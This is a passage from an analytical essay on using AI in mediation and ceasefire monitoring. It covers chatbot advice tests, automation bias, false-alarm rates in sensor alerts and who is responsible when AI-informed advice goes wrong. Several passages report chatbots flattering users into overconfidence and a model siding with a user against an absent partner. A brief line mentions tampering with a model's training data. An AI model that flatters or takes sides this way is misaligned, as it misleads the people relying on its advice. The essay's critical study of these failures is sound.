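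The report itself contains a mistake that would be hard to notice. Its method section numbers the Sudanese scenario 2 and the Syrian one 3, but the collection of answers and the scores reverse these numbers. Anyone who matched the table of scores to the method section would attribute the Aleppo results to Darfur.

### The retests

Less than two weeks after the report, IFIT tried a simple remedy, described in *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025). The researchers added a paragraph before the prompts telling the model to ask clarifying questions, disclose risks and consider alternatives to negotiation, among other things. The average score rose by 17.3 points. ChatGPT went from 24.8 to 59.7 and DeepSeek from 20.7 to 50.3, so both passed. The average score for checking facts before advising rose from 0.18 to 4.65.

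These gains are somewhat inflated. The added paragraph went through the ten scoring questions almost one by one, so it gave the models the marking scheme. The twelve answers, which IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* makes available, also cover only Mexico and Syria, while the "before" scores are averages that include Sudan. On Mexico and Syria alone, ChatGPT had originally scored 28.1, so its gain is still more than 30 points, which is a lot for one paragraph. Anyone investigating bad advice therefore needs the prompt as well as the name of the model, because the same model can pass or fail depending on what the user typed.

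A year later the institute repeated the original test with the same scenarios and the same six chatbots. It published the scores in *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026).

| Chatbot | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 |

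No model passed, though ChatGPT came close. A mediator who chose Gemini because it ranked first in 2025 would have been using the second-lowest scorer a year later. Scores may have improved partly because newer models were trained on the scenarios. The prompts have been public since July 2025, and the open data set, IFIT's *AI on the Frontline* (2025), was released that December. Anyone who distrusts IFIT's raters can use the data set to score the 2025 answers again.

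Two AI companies have seen similar faults in ordinary conversations. According to an internal OpenAI document that the New York Times described in November 2026, ChatGPT tends to start its analysis before it has gathered enough context. Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, a French summary of the story, adds that Anthropic found Claude sometimes blamed a user's partner based only on the user's account. Anthropic says it has since changed its training to reduce this. These faults are a risk for mediators, who often work from one side's brief or one private meeting at a time.

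### Where AI did better than people

In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues compared language models with novice mediators. The disputes were role-plays between people who had signed up online. In the scenario, a buyer ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey and received a plain one, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other.

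In the first study, novices read recorded disputes message by message and could intervene with a message of their own. GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, did the same. Another 106 people each compared a human intervention with an AI one in the same dispute, without knowing which was which. Seventy-one preferred the AI's and 35 the human's. On a scale from 1 to 10 for making a settlement more likely, they rated the AI's message 7.4 and the novice's 6.3.

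The comparison covered only 20 disputes, and in all of them both the human and the model had decided to intervene. No buyer or seller received any of the messages, so the result concerns what outside raters found convincing.

In the second study, human novices mediated 98 live disputes but made little difference. The parties settled 81% of the time when the mediator spoke up and 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a gap that chance could easily explain. Beating mediators at this level is a low bar for a model, and neither study compared the model with an experienced professional.

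Hale and colleagues then asked a newer model, GPT-4o, where it would have intervened in each conversation. Among the mediators whose timing was closest to the model's, 11% of disputes ended without a settlement, against 29% for the rest. They measured the difference in timing as

*D* = Σᵢ | Σⱼ≤ᵢ (*x*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ) |

where *x*ⱼ is 1 if the human intervened after message *j* and 0 otherwise, and *y*ⱼ is the same for the model. This formula gives larger distances in longer conversations. Suppose the model would step in after messages 3 and 5 and the human only after message 3. The inner sum is 0 until message 5 and −1 from then until the end. Each message from the fifth onward therefore adds 1 to *D*, which comes to 4 in a conversation of 8 messages and 16 in one of 20. Long quarrels may simply be harder to settle, in which case the mediators would look unlike the model because their disputes were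 going badly. The researchers also found fewer failures when humans and the model gave the same kind of reason for intervening, a measure that does not grow with length in this way. But the model never spoke to the parties, and Hale and colleagues say that someone has to test that before drawing firm conclusions.

The main evidence for humanitarian work comes from *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2024). Frontline negotiators bargain with armed groups and officials for access to people who need aid. They prepare with templates, such as a table that sorts agreed facts from contested ones and shared norms from conflicting ones. Filling one in can take a week or more, but GPT-4 took seconds. Across 30 runs, its tables for one real case had an average similarity of 0.93 to those of practitioners. The average was 0.92 for a template on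 each side's positions, reasoning and motives.

These scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Ma and colleagues compared the texts using BERT embeddings and cosine similarity, as in the Yemen project, so the scores may be high simply because the texts are long. Without a baseline, such as the score for a template from a different case, nobody can tell whether 0.93 is high. A table that left out the one commander who controls the road might well score about the same.

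Ma and colleagues also gave the model the same task 30 times and treated the similarity of its answers as a sign of reliability. But the answers can be similar and still wrong, for example if they all leave out the same commander. The answers varied most for stakeholder maps, which show who matters and how much influence they have. Similarity fell to about 0.77 in the worst pairs, although the measure compares the centres of the drawn maps, so some of the variation could come from layout.

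The 13 experienced negotiators interviewed mostly liked the idea. They wanted help with long documents and with thinking of new arguments, but they worried about Western bias, confidentiality and relying on the tool too much. "I think it's important to do your own analysis," one said.

### Automation bias

People who recommend human review of AI output assume that the reviewer will notice errors. Automation bias makes this less likely in two ways. People act on wrong output, as when a mediator tells a contractor that a conditional demand is fixed. They also fail to look for something because the output omits it, as when the mediator never asks whether a certificate would release the money.

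A mediator with a one-day case and two long briefs uses a summary to read less, and after a tool has been right twenty times, the mediator has good reason to trust it the next time. Hale and colleagues cite research showing that people may keep relying on a system that did well at first even after it starts to fail. The same research found that AI explanations can increase over-reliance, so asking the model to justify its summary may make the mediator more confident without making the summary more accurate.

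Recent experiments suggest that AI advice can change how sure people are as well as what they believe. In March 2026 *Science* published a study by Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues on chatbots that flatter their users. Sparks (2026), in *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students*, reports that people who used these chatbots became more convinced that they were right, less willing to consider other people's perspectives and less willing to repair a relationship after a disagreement. Even short conversations could have this effect. It matters most directly for the parties, some of whom already arrive at mediation certain they will win because of a chatbot, but a mediator who tries out a theory of the case on a flattering model runs the same risk.

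In another experiment, according to West Virginia University's newsletter *From the AI Frontier* (2026), AI advice cut people's accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised their confidence from 30% to 76%. The task was very hard, since people were right only 27% of the time without help, so the size of the fall may not carry over to mediation. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a confident reviewer has less reason to open the original document.

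*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. If mediators follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make some of them less careful. The participants were members of the public, though, and each aircraft was either friendly or hostile. Mediators rarely find out for certain whether an AI summary was fair, so they have fewer chances to learn when the tool is wrong.

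Mediators cannot rely on their own impression of how a session went. In the live jersey disputes, the mediators rated their contribution more highly than the buyers and sellers did. They also cannot safely leave the checking to a second model. IFIT tried using language models to score the 2025 answers and gave up because the models scored too generously, even when instructed to follow each criterion carefully. Newer models may be stricter, but a mediator would need evidence of that before relying on one.

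### Which errors a mediator can see

Errors are easiest to find when the output contains something specific to look up. Three of the Aleppo answers give specific months for agreements between the Kurdish-led forces and the Syrian government. A mediator can check each date against news reports in a few minutes. Misquoted sums, misspelt names and invented court cases are similarly easy to find.

Errors of emphasis are harder to find. Claude's answer described Kurdish control of the woman's neighbourhood as more solid after the agreements. Gemini's described a gradual return of state authority, with most Kurdish-led fighters withdrawing. Both accounts may come from the same local deal, and if so, both could be free of false statements. But they suggest asking different people for protection. Someone who read only one answer would have no reason to suspect that the other version existed. IFIT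 recommends comparing several models, which would have exposed this disagreement. Comparison is less useful when the models agree, because they are trained on much the same text and can make the same mistake.

When an AI answer omits an actor, a reviewer has no claim to check. The teacher in Darfur had asked about the foreign governments that enable the war. ChatGPT's answer named the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Russia, and DeepSeek's named the Emirates, Egypt and the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The answers from Claude and Mistral referred to foreign involvement without naming any country. A Darfuri activist would probably supply the missing names from memory, but a newly appointed envoy's assistant might not. IFIT's scoring did not catch the omission either, because none of its ten questions covers whether an answer names the main actors. Claude's answer scored higher than ChatGPT's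 or DeepSeek's.

Suppose a summary contains 40 statements and one is false. A mediator who checks ten at random has a one in four chance of finding it, and one who checks all 40 will find it. But checking all 40 statements against their sources will not reveal a condition or an actor that the summary left out.

A biased summary can pass the same check. Suppose that in ceasefire talks the government says it will open a road if the rebels pull back from it, and the rebels say they will stop shelling if the government releases prisoners. A model writes, "The government offered to open the road. The rebels demanded the release of prisoners." Each sentence has a source, but the summary presents the government's conditional offer as a concession and the rebels' conditional offer as a demand. A mediator who reads it may put more pressure on the rebels than on the government.

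Mediators can spot such errors more easily if, before reading the output, they list the actors, conditions and risks that a good summary should include. They can then check the summary against the list, much as IFIT's raters used their ten questions. This is less work than reading everything twice, but it won't catch errors about anything the mediator didn't think to list.

The parties are better at catching tilt. Mediators who practise looping could read an AI summary back to each party. The rebels would quickly point out that they had offered to stop shelling. But a party has little reason to correct a mistake that helps it. If the mediator in the hospital case had read the summary back to the hospital, the hospital might well have agreed that it insisted on keeping the £200,000.

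## Naming the party that broke a ceasefire from automated monitoring

Violation attribution means naming the party that broke a ceasefire. Each side gains when the other is blamed, so a mediator who accuses the wrong side cannot expect both parties to help correct the mistake. A wrong accusation also calls for error attribution, which means finding out which sensor, program or person identified the wrong side.

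Mediators have practical reasons to want to know who fired. *Widening the ceasefire toolkit* (Dando, Egeland and Schutte, 2025) points out that many violations come from local grievances or misunderstandings rather than a decision at the top. A mediator who knows whose unit fired can ask its leaders to restrain it before the other side retaliates. Otherwise, the mediator has to appeal to both sides, which annoys the side that held its fire. But a wrongly accused party may stop cooperating altogether.

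### From a signal to an accusation

| Step | What software can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: did anything happen? | Pick out explosions, movement or changes in an image | Place the sensors and set the threshold for an alert |
| Classification: what was it? | Label people and vehicles, estimate the size of a blast | Tell shelling from quarrying, and decide whether the agreement bans the act |
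| Location: where and when? | Calculate the place and time of an explosion | Compare the result with reports and visits |
| Direction of fire: where did it come from? | Indicate the direction of nearby small-arms fire | Examine craters and damaged walls |
| Naming the party: who did it? | Gather and summarise the evidence | Judge who held the ground, who had the weapon and whether someone staged the attack |

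NORSAR is a Norwegian research institute that specialises in detecting nuclear tests. Between 24 February and 3 November 2022, its software automatically detected, located and timed 1,282 explosions in an area of about 300 by 220 kilometres in north-western Ukraine. The signals came from 24 seismometers near Malyn that belong to the nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring network.

The software uses a method for finding very small earthquakes. It treats every point on a map as a possible source, works out how long a tremor from there would take to reach each sensor, shifts the recordings by those times and adds them up:

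*S*(*x*, *t*) = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*t* + *τ*ᵢ(*x*))

Here *f*ᵢ is the strength of the signal at sensor *i*, and *τ*ᵢ(*x*) is the travel time from point *x* to that sensor. At the true place and time, the tremors line up and the sum is large. The team set a low detection threshold to miss few explosions, then removed false alarms by hand. The catalogue agreed well with a public map of reported attacks and included many attacks that the media had missed.

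Classification was less certain. The largest blast the team could definitely link to an attack rather than a quarry was a missile strike on Chernihiv on 10 March 2022. The upper estimate of its power was too high for any known Russian conventional weapon, while the lower estimate fitted an Iskander missile with its heaviest warhead. The existing sensors also generally missed hand grenades and light mortars.

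The main limitation of seismic monitoring is that it finds where a shell exploded, which is usually not where it was fired. Dando and colleagues accept that no remote sensor can always settle attribution on its own. Seismology helped establish that explosions had damaged the Nord Stream pipelines and the Kakhovka dam, but it could not identify who set them off.

South Korea's army has started to run recognition software on cameras in the demilitarised zone, the strip that separates the country from North Korea. Bosack (2026), who used to help enforce the armistice for the UN Command, warns in *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* that North Korean soldiers do manual work there, and that their axes and tools can look like small arms, especially on thermal images. The party is easy to name there because everyone knows whose soldiers work on which side of the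 line, so an accusation depends almost entirely on whether the software has mistaken an axe for a rifle.

### How far the OSCE mission went in Ukraine

The largest test of technology in ceasefire monitoring was the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine, which the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran from 2014 to 2022. It had almost 700 civilian monitors, along with drones, fixed cameras and satellite images, but its task did not include determining who was responsible for violations. *Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025) reports that the mission documented over 1.5 million violations between 2016 and 2021, or nearly 700 a day.

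The monitors usually reported the direction of fire but did not name the party that fired. In September 2021, they examined four holes in the wall of an apartment block in Dokuchaievsk, in separatist-held territory, and attributed them to an undetermined weapon fired "from a westerly or south-westerly direction" (OSCE, 2021). In another OSCE report that month, they recorded craters and shattered windows but could not determine the weapon or the direction of fire.

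A direction like the one in Dokuchaievsk covers an arc of at least 45 degrees. If the gun was 10 kilometres away, that arc is nearly 8 kilometres wide. This may be enough to show which side fired if the front line is straight, but if the line bends, the arc can include positions of both armies.

News outlets have used monitors' findings about the direction of fire to support accusations. In January 2015 a rocket attack at a roadblock near Volnovakha killed 12 civilians on a bus. The monitors studied five craters and concluded that the rockets had come from the north-north-east. The Kyiv Post's *Passenger bus near Volnovakha shelled from north-north-eastern direction* adds that this meant the attack came from separatist territory. That May the Russian state agency TASS publicised a similar finding about Horlivka, a separatist-held town where shelling from the north-north-west had killed three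 people. Both findings were true, and each outlet chose the one that suited its own side.

In *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, Verjee and Sticher argue that the mission's reluctance to assign blame was a fundamental weakness. The mission needed the approval of all the states concerned, including Russia, so it avoided naming the violator even where readers could infer it. Western governments then mostly condemned the separatists, while Russia and its allies condemned Ukraine. Neither side heard much criticism from its own supporters, which might have carried more weight. Verjee and Sticher want any new mission to have explicit authority to name the violator in public whenever possible.

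PeaceRep's *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021) takes the opposing view, that monitoring is better at building confidence and channels of communication than at policing violations. The mission might also have lost access if it had named violators. The OSCE also chaired the working talks in Ukraine, so an accusation by its monitors would have come from the mediator's own organisation. But partisan readers treated the mission's compass bearings as accusations anyway, so it already faced part of this problem. A former member told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that the number of recorded violations "didn't matter" without political follow-up, and naming the violators probably wouldn't have mattered without it either.

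### Proposals and arrangements in 2025 and 2026

Qatar hosts talks between the Colombian government and the EGC, an armed group also known as the Clan del Golfo. Rafael Dean Brown, a legal adviser and mediator in the Qatari delegation, used these talks as a case study at a webinar in May 2026. The Centre for International Law's summary, *Peace in the Age of AI* (2026), lists the possible tools he considered: CCTV, satellite alerts, drones, software that detects misinformation, and a system that combines the data to find emerging hotspots. The summary does not describe any of them as in use.

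The parties' own monitoring arrangement relies entirely on people. The *Protocolo para el Seguimiento, Monitoreo y Verificación de los Compromisos de Paz* (Peace Agreements Database, 2025), which they signed in December 2025, sets up a body with one representative each from the government, the EGC and a mission of the Organization of American States. The body records and assesses incidents and decides by consensus, so an accused party can block a finding against itself. The protocol contains no ceasefire clause and mentions neither AI nor sensors. Breaches of many of the promises it covers, such as not recruiting children and not interfering in elections, would be nearly invisible to a satellite.

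Responsible Statecraft reported in late 2025 that the technology companies Palantir and Dataminr had a presence at the American-run centre that monitors the Gaza ceasefire. This does not show that their software identifies violations. For Ukraine, UATV's *The Easter ceasefire exposed the weakness of temporary silence regimes* describes growing support for a plan in which the United States would take over technical monitoring with satellites, drones and AI. Both arrangements would leave one government, the United States, in control of the evidence.

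A local truce in Oleshky, a Russian-held town on the Dnipro, allowed close to 800 people to leave between 27 October and 1 November 2026. The Ukrainian negotiator Davyd Arakhamia admitted that the parties forgot to include any way of checking incidents during the first 24 hours. Better detection would not solve that problem. According to UA.News' *In Oleshky, during the ceasefire, the parties were allowed to spy*, the parties then let each side keep two drones in the air to film violations. Arakhamia told journalists that he had demanded video before putting any complaint to the other side.

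On the last evening of the Oleshky truce, the two monitors, one from each side, agreed that nobody had broken it. The next day Ukraine's General Staff reported that Russia had used the truce to rotate troops and bring up ammunition. Boserup, in *Two Monitors Watched Oleshky for Six Days and Found Nothing Wrong*, thinks both statements may be true, because the agreement stopped the shooting but didn't clearly ban anything else. But 24 Kanal's *Під час перемир'я в Олешках сторони слідкували один за одним* mentions an official ban on moving vehicles during the evacuation. If that ban applied to the Russian convoys, the monitors overlooked violations. Software can label a truck in a drone video, but whether the truck was allowed to be there depends on what the parties agreed. The Minsk agreements, which the OSCE mission monitored, did not define a violation either.

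### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose, for illustration, that a system checks 10,000 map squares a day and that real violations happen in 10 of them. It detects 90% of real violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other squares. It will then produce about 9 true alerts and 100 false ones:

P(violation | alert) = (0.9 × 10) / (0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 9,990) ≈ 0.08

Only about one alert in twelve is real, even though the system classifies about 99% of squares correctly and its maker could truthfully advertise that figure. The alerts also become less reliable as the ceasefire improves. With one real violation a day instead of ten, fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real.

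A mediator who has only one such alert may tell both parties that the system flagged possible activity near a certain village, that most alerts of this kind are false, and that monitors would like to visit. The mediator may also ask both sides what their units were doing, but the alert alone does not justify naming either side as the violator.

A second sensor helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, about 8 true alerts and 1 false one would pass both, so 89% of the remaining alerts would be real. But two cameras that both mistake an axe for a rifle are not independent. The mediator also needs to know who was responsible. If analysts pick the right side 90% of the time, the chance that an accusation is correct falls to about 80%. A mediator who accused someone after each of these nine alerts would be wrong about twice a day.

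Staff who get a hundred false alarms a day may also start to ignore alerts, and automation bias can lead staff to pass alerts on unchecked. At the same webinar, Martin Wählisch called human oversight a false comfort where people merely validate outputs they cannot question.

Uneven coverage can make one side look worse than the other even if every alert is true. If each side commits 100 violations a day, and the sensors catch 90 by one and 50 by the other, the first will appear to have committed almost twice as many. Friedrich and Mackiewicz describe a similar imbalance in Ukraine, where obstruction in separatist-held areas led the monitoring mission to concentrate on territory under government control. A mediator who quotes totals should also say how much of each side's territory the monitors could see.

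### Evidence the parties can check

The Berkeley Protocol offers a standard for handling evidence in investigations that use public digital material, such as online videos. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office first published it in 2020. It requires a chain of custody, a dated record of who has held each piece of evidence and what they did with it. Investigators also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The same practices suit drone footage and sensor data. Kemp (2026), in *Enabling Peace*, recommends chain-of-custody safeguards for a ceasefire in Ukraine, together with a digital watermark that shows whether an image is authentic.

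For AI-informed analysis, the record would also have to include the model version, the alert threshold, and the name of anyone who overruled the software. Even then, proof that nobody changed a file would not show that the software read it correctly. The webinar's speakers also warned that someone could tamper with a model's training data without the user noticing.

Stated confidence levels address part of this problem if each step has its own. A monitor might report high confidence that three shells hit a village at 02:14, moderate confidence that they were 122 mm artillery, low confidence that they came from the north-west, and no finding on who fired. A mediator can raise the first two points with both parties the same morning and leave the rest until someone has examined the craters. Boserup relays a timetable from the field strategist Wahidullah Noorzai that calls for a preliminary assessment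 of serious incidents within six hours and a formal finding within 24 hours where the evidence allows. Deadlines like these would give the mediator something to tell an angry commander in the meantime.

Joint review lets the parties test the evidence themselves. Kemp suggests a centre that both sides can feed information into and consult, with AI helping to synthesise it. He also suggests that monitors and representatives of the parties visit the scene together. Each side can then point out errors, such as a farm mistaken for a gun position. But a joint body works only while both sides take part. Russia withdrew its staff from a joint centre with Ukraine in 2017, and a consensus rule like the one in the Colombian protocol gives the accused party a veto. The Colombian protocol reduces this problem by having the mission of the Organization of American States send its own report every two months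 to both parties and the mediating countries. If the parties disagree, a mediator could pass on the agreed facts with each side's explanation.

Monitors have a serious objection to this openness. If they publish their sources and methods, armed men learn what to destroy and when to hide. Snipers shot out some of the OSCE mission's cameras, and monitors suspected the parties of timing certain activities for when no satellite was overhead. A detailed account may also expose a villager who reported shelling.

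Bosack replies that transparency does not require disclosing sensitive technical details. Monitors can say which systems they use, for what purpose and under what limits, without giving positions or flight times. Secrecy is also risky, because the parties may mistake monitoring for spying, as Kemp notes of the OSCE's experience, and treat the monitors as spies. Some evidence is fairly safe to disclose. Seismic sensors can be placed in bunkers far from the front, so telling the parties that the sensors detected an explosion does little to help an attacker target the equipment.

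The accused party cannot test evidence that the monitors withhold. A third party that both sides accept could inspect all the evidence and check whether it supports the published finding. Without such an inspector, if the finding depends on a secret source, the mediator would do better to ask about the incident in private than to name the party in public.

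## Who is responsible when a human acts on a machine's advice

When the wrong side is blamed for a ceasefire violation, an investigator may trace the error to the exact sensor, program or analyst and still not know who should be held responsible. The sensor's maker may have published its error rate, the analyst may have had only ten minutes to assess the evidence, and the envoy's superiors may have wanted to know by that evening which side was at fault.

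The case of the hospital and the building contractor is small enough to work through person by person. Suppose that an investigator has every file and finds that six people or organisations contributed to the contractor's loss of £200,000:

- The data supplier, a scanning firm, turned the hospital's paper brief into text and garbled the line about the fire-safety certificate.
- The model developer sold a tool that summarises damaged pages as confidently as clean ones and adds a general warning about unreadable text at the end.
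- The analyst, who is the mediator's assistant, cut the warning to fit the summary on one page.
- The mediator told the contractor that the hospital's demand was fixed, without opening the brief.
- The mandate-giver, a mediation centre, appointed the mediator, chose the tool and paid for one hour of reading.
- The contractor had the certificate on file, never asked why the hospital wanted the money, and signed.

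### Many hands

When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he rejected two common responses. One holds the person at the top responsible, but that person often accepts responsibility in public and suffers no consequences. The other holds the whole organisation responsible, which, he adds in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), either makes all its members equally blameworthy or excuses them all.

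Thompson judges each person separately. To be responsible, a person must have helped cause the result, by act or omission, and must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

The usual test of a cause is whether the result would have happened without it. Nearly everyone in the hospital case meets this test, because any one of a clean scan, a warning left in place, ten minutes with page 41 or a question from the contractor would probably have saved the money. The assistant might reply that the mediator never reads warnings, so cutting this one made no difference. Thompson answers that if this excuse works for one person, it works for the next, until nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result had nothing else been sufficient to produce it.

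The condition about ignorance distinguishes better between the people involved. Ignorance does not excuse negligence, and people can be negligent without foreseeing the particular mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A mediator who relies on AI summaries should know that they can leave out a condition. The scanning firm should have known that some lines would come out garbled, but it did not know which line was worth £200,000.

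Braham and van Hees distinguish two forms of Thompson's problem. In a responsibility void, nobody is responsible for the outcome, while in fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the hospital case is fragmented, since the firm is responsible for the garbled line, the assistant for the missing warning, and the mediator for the false statement that changed the contractor's mind.

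Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, criticises the common assumption that whoever makes a decision takes the blame for it and the adviser takes none. In mediation, this assumption has the odd result that the assistant escapes blame because the mediator chose what to say, and the mediator escapes blame because the contractor chose to sign. But even the common view makes an exception for advisers who act wrongly in ways the decision-maker could not be expected to allow for, and the contractor had no reason to expect that the mediator hadn't read page 41.

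Thompson admits that his method has a limit, because in large disasters the harm can exceed the combined wrongdoing of the individuals involved. That is not a serious problem when £200,000 is at stake, but it would be if a similar omission led to the shelling of a town. He proposes making named people responsible for finding and correcting weaknesses in the organisation, so that if they fail, everyone knows whom to blame next time. These people need to be independent and to know the organisation well, and he accepts that these requirements can conflict. In the hospital case, someone at the mediation centre would do this job. A mediator who works alone both chooses and uses the tool, and has nobody to share the job with.

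*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) also warns against inquiries that avoid naming individuals. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided naming them, and the paper points out that the commission's report used phrases such as "information was not shared", which did not show which job to redesign. A peace organisation reviewing a failed mediation would be tempted to use similar phrases.

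### When nobody seems to be in control

Thompson assumes that someone could have done otherwise. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines this is no longer true. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control, because the manual sets out what the machine will do. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
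3. A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict.
4. For some harms, therefore, neither has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

One example is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this.

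The third step is true of particular errors but much less true of kinds of error. The lift's manufacturer knew that a system that learns by trial and error would sometimes leave people waiting. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible. But people are routinely responsible for risks they knowingly take. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is responsible, even though the driver could not have predicted which child would step into the road.

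Matthias considers having a human expert verify the output and take responsibility for it. He dismisses this because his example, a system for diagnosing lung cancer, is meant for places that have no expert. A mediator who has the brief can check the output against it. Anyone can read page 41, so there is no responsibility gap in the hospital case.

Matthias's argument applies better to the Yemen heat maps, because mediators could not check the distances on them against the comments. If a mediator had acted on a wrong distance, the mediator, the researchers and the model's developer could all have said they had no way of noticing. Matthias thinks society cannot give up such machines because some tasks are impossible without them. That may be true of planetary exploration, but a mediator can leave a chart that nobody can check out of the talks, and is responsible for choosing to use it.

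### The nearest human

Matthias worries that nobody will take the blame, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that it will fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

In 1979 operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank and managers had put off dealing with a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the plane, killing all 228 people aboard. American headlines focused on the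 pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had started replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on that plane.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the software. The technicians could not see the fault, and by the time the story broke, months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer. She concludes that crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident in which the operator could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

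The mediator is an obvious person to blame, because the contractor has spent a day with them and has probably never heard of the scanning firm. That blame is fair if the mediator could easily have checked the AI's analysis. The pilots of Flight 447 had less than five minutes between their sensors freezing and the crash, but a mediator can open the brief at any time before the session. Blame is less fair if the centre insists on the tool, pays for one hour of preparation and assigns two 60-page briefs. Most mediations are private, so the publicity that Elish describes mainly threatens peace envoys.

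### Four gaps or none

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think Matthias described only one of several problems. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, and each can have its own gap.

| Kind of responsibility | How AI can open a gap | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: deserving blame for a wrong | People have a genuine excuse because they could not predict or prevent the harm | Small, because several people could have prevented it |
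| Moral accountability: explaining one's reasons to others | Users cannot explain an opaque output | The mediator cannot say why the demand looked fixed |
| Public accountability: public officials explaining themselves to a public forum | Decisions move to technical staff and private firms that nobody scrutinises | Hardly applies to a private mediation, but would apply to a UN envoy |
| Active responsibility: preventing harm in advance | People do not see prevention as their job, or lack the skill or motivation for it | Nobody tested the tool on scanned pages |

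The last of these gaps probably did the most damage, because it opened before anyone made a visible mistake.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also answer Simpson and Müller, two philosophers who accept that AI may leave some accidents with nobody to blame. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. But engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge looks like, while people still disagree about what it means for an AI system. Mediators have the same problem, since a rule that they must check summaries "reasonably" leaves it unclear whether they should read one page or sixty.

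Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) denies that technology has created a responsibility gap. He describes responsibility as a flexible process that people can extend to new things. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), he sets out how people might hold AI systems themselves responsible. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* adds that people find out who is responsible partly by demanding reasons.

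This works well for the humans in the hospital case, since the contractor can reasonably demand an explanation from any of them. It works badly for the model, which may explain its own omission wrongly and cannot repay £200,000. Confidentiality may also prevent the humans from answering, in which case the contractor would be no better off even if Tigard is right that someone is responsible.

None of these philosophers wrote about commercial mediation. Applied to the hospital case, their arguments give roughly these results:

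| Position | Who should answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson | The mediator most, then the assistant and the centre. The scanning firm, the developer and perhaps the contractor answer for smaller parts | Each contributed and could have acted differently |
| Matthias | The mediator, who could check, and the scanning firm for its bad scan. Possibly nobody for the model's own omission | Responsibility requires control |
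| Elish | The centre and the developer as well as the mediator, who is likely to get most of the blame | Blame should follow control |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | All six for different things, including the centre and the developer for failing to prevent the error | Responsibility takes several forms |
| Tigard | Anyone from whom it makes sense to demand reasons, possibly including the AI system | People can adapt how they hold others responsible |

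### What the parties agreed to

The contractor is the victim, but it also chose the outcome. A mediator could argue that people are responsible for the consequences of deals they freely accept, so the contractor, which freely accepted this one, is responsible for its own loss.

The weak point is the word "freely". Matthias's first step applies to parties as much as to operators. The contractor knew the price and could have walked away, but it did not know that a document in its own filing cabinet would release the money. Its signature covers risks it could weigh, such as the chance that a court would have awarded more, but not a false statement about what the hospital wanted, because the contractor relied on that statement in deciding to sign.

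*Owning Decisions*, an article on AI decision support, separates being accountable for an action from whether the action expresses the person who performs it. A mediator who repeats a model's sentence is accountable for it, but the sentence does not express the mediator's judgement. The contractor had agreed to rely on that judgement and thought it was hearing the mediator's own reading of the brief.

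Small changes to the facts can shift responsibility to the contractor:

- If the two sides had exchanged briefs, the contractor's solicitor could have read page 41. The contractor would then share the responsibility, but the mediator would still have to answer for saying something false.
- The mediator might have said, "AI wrote this summary and I haven't checked the £200,000, so ask the hospital before you decide." A contractor who signed without asking would have accepted most of the risk. A line in the mediation contract saying that the mediator may use AI would do much less, because it would not tell the contractor which statement to doubt.
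- If the contractor needed cash so badly that it would have given up the money anyway, the mediator was careless but the carelessness cost nothing. Otherwise the cost depends on what the hospital would have done. If there was a 90% chance that it would have released the money, the mistake cost the contractor £180,000 on average.

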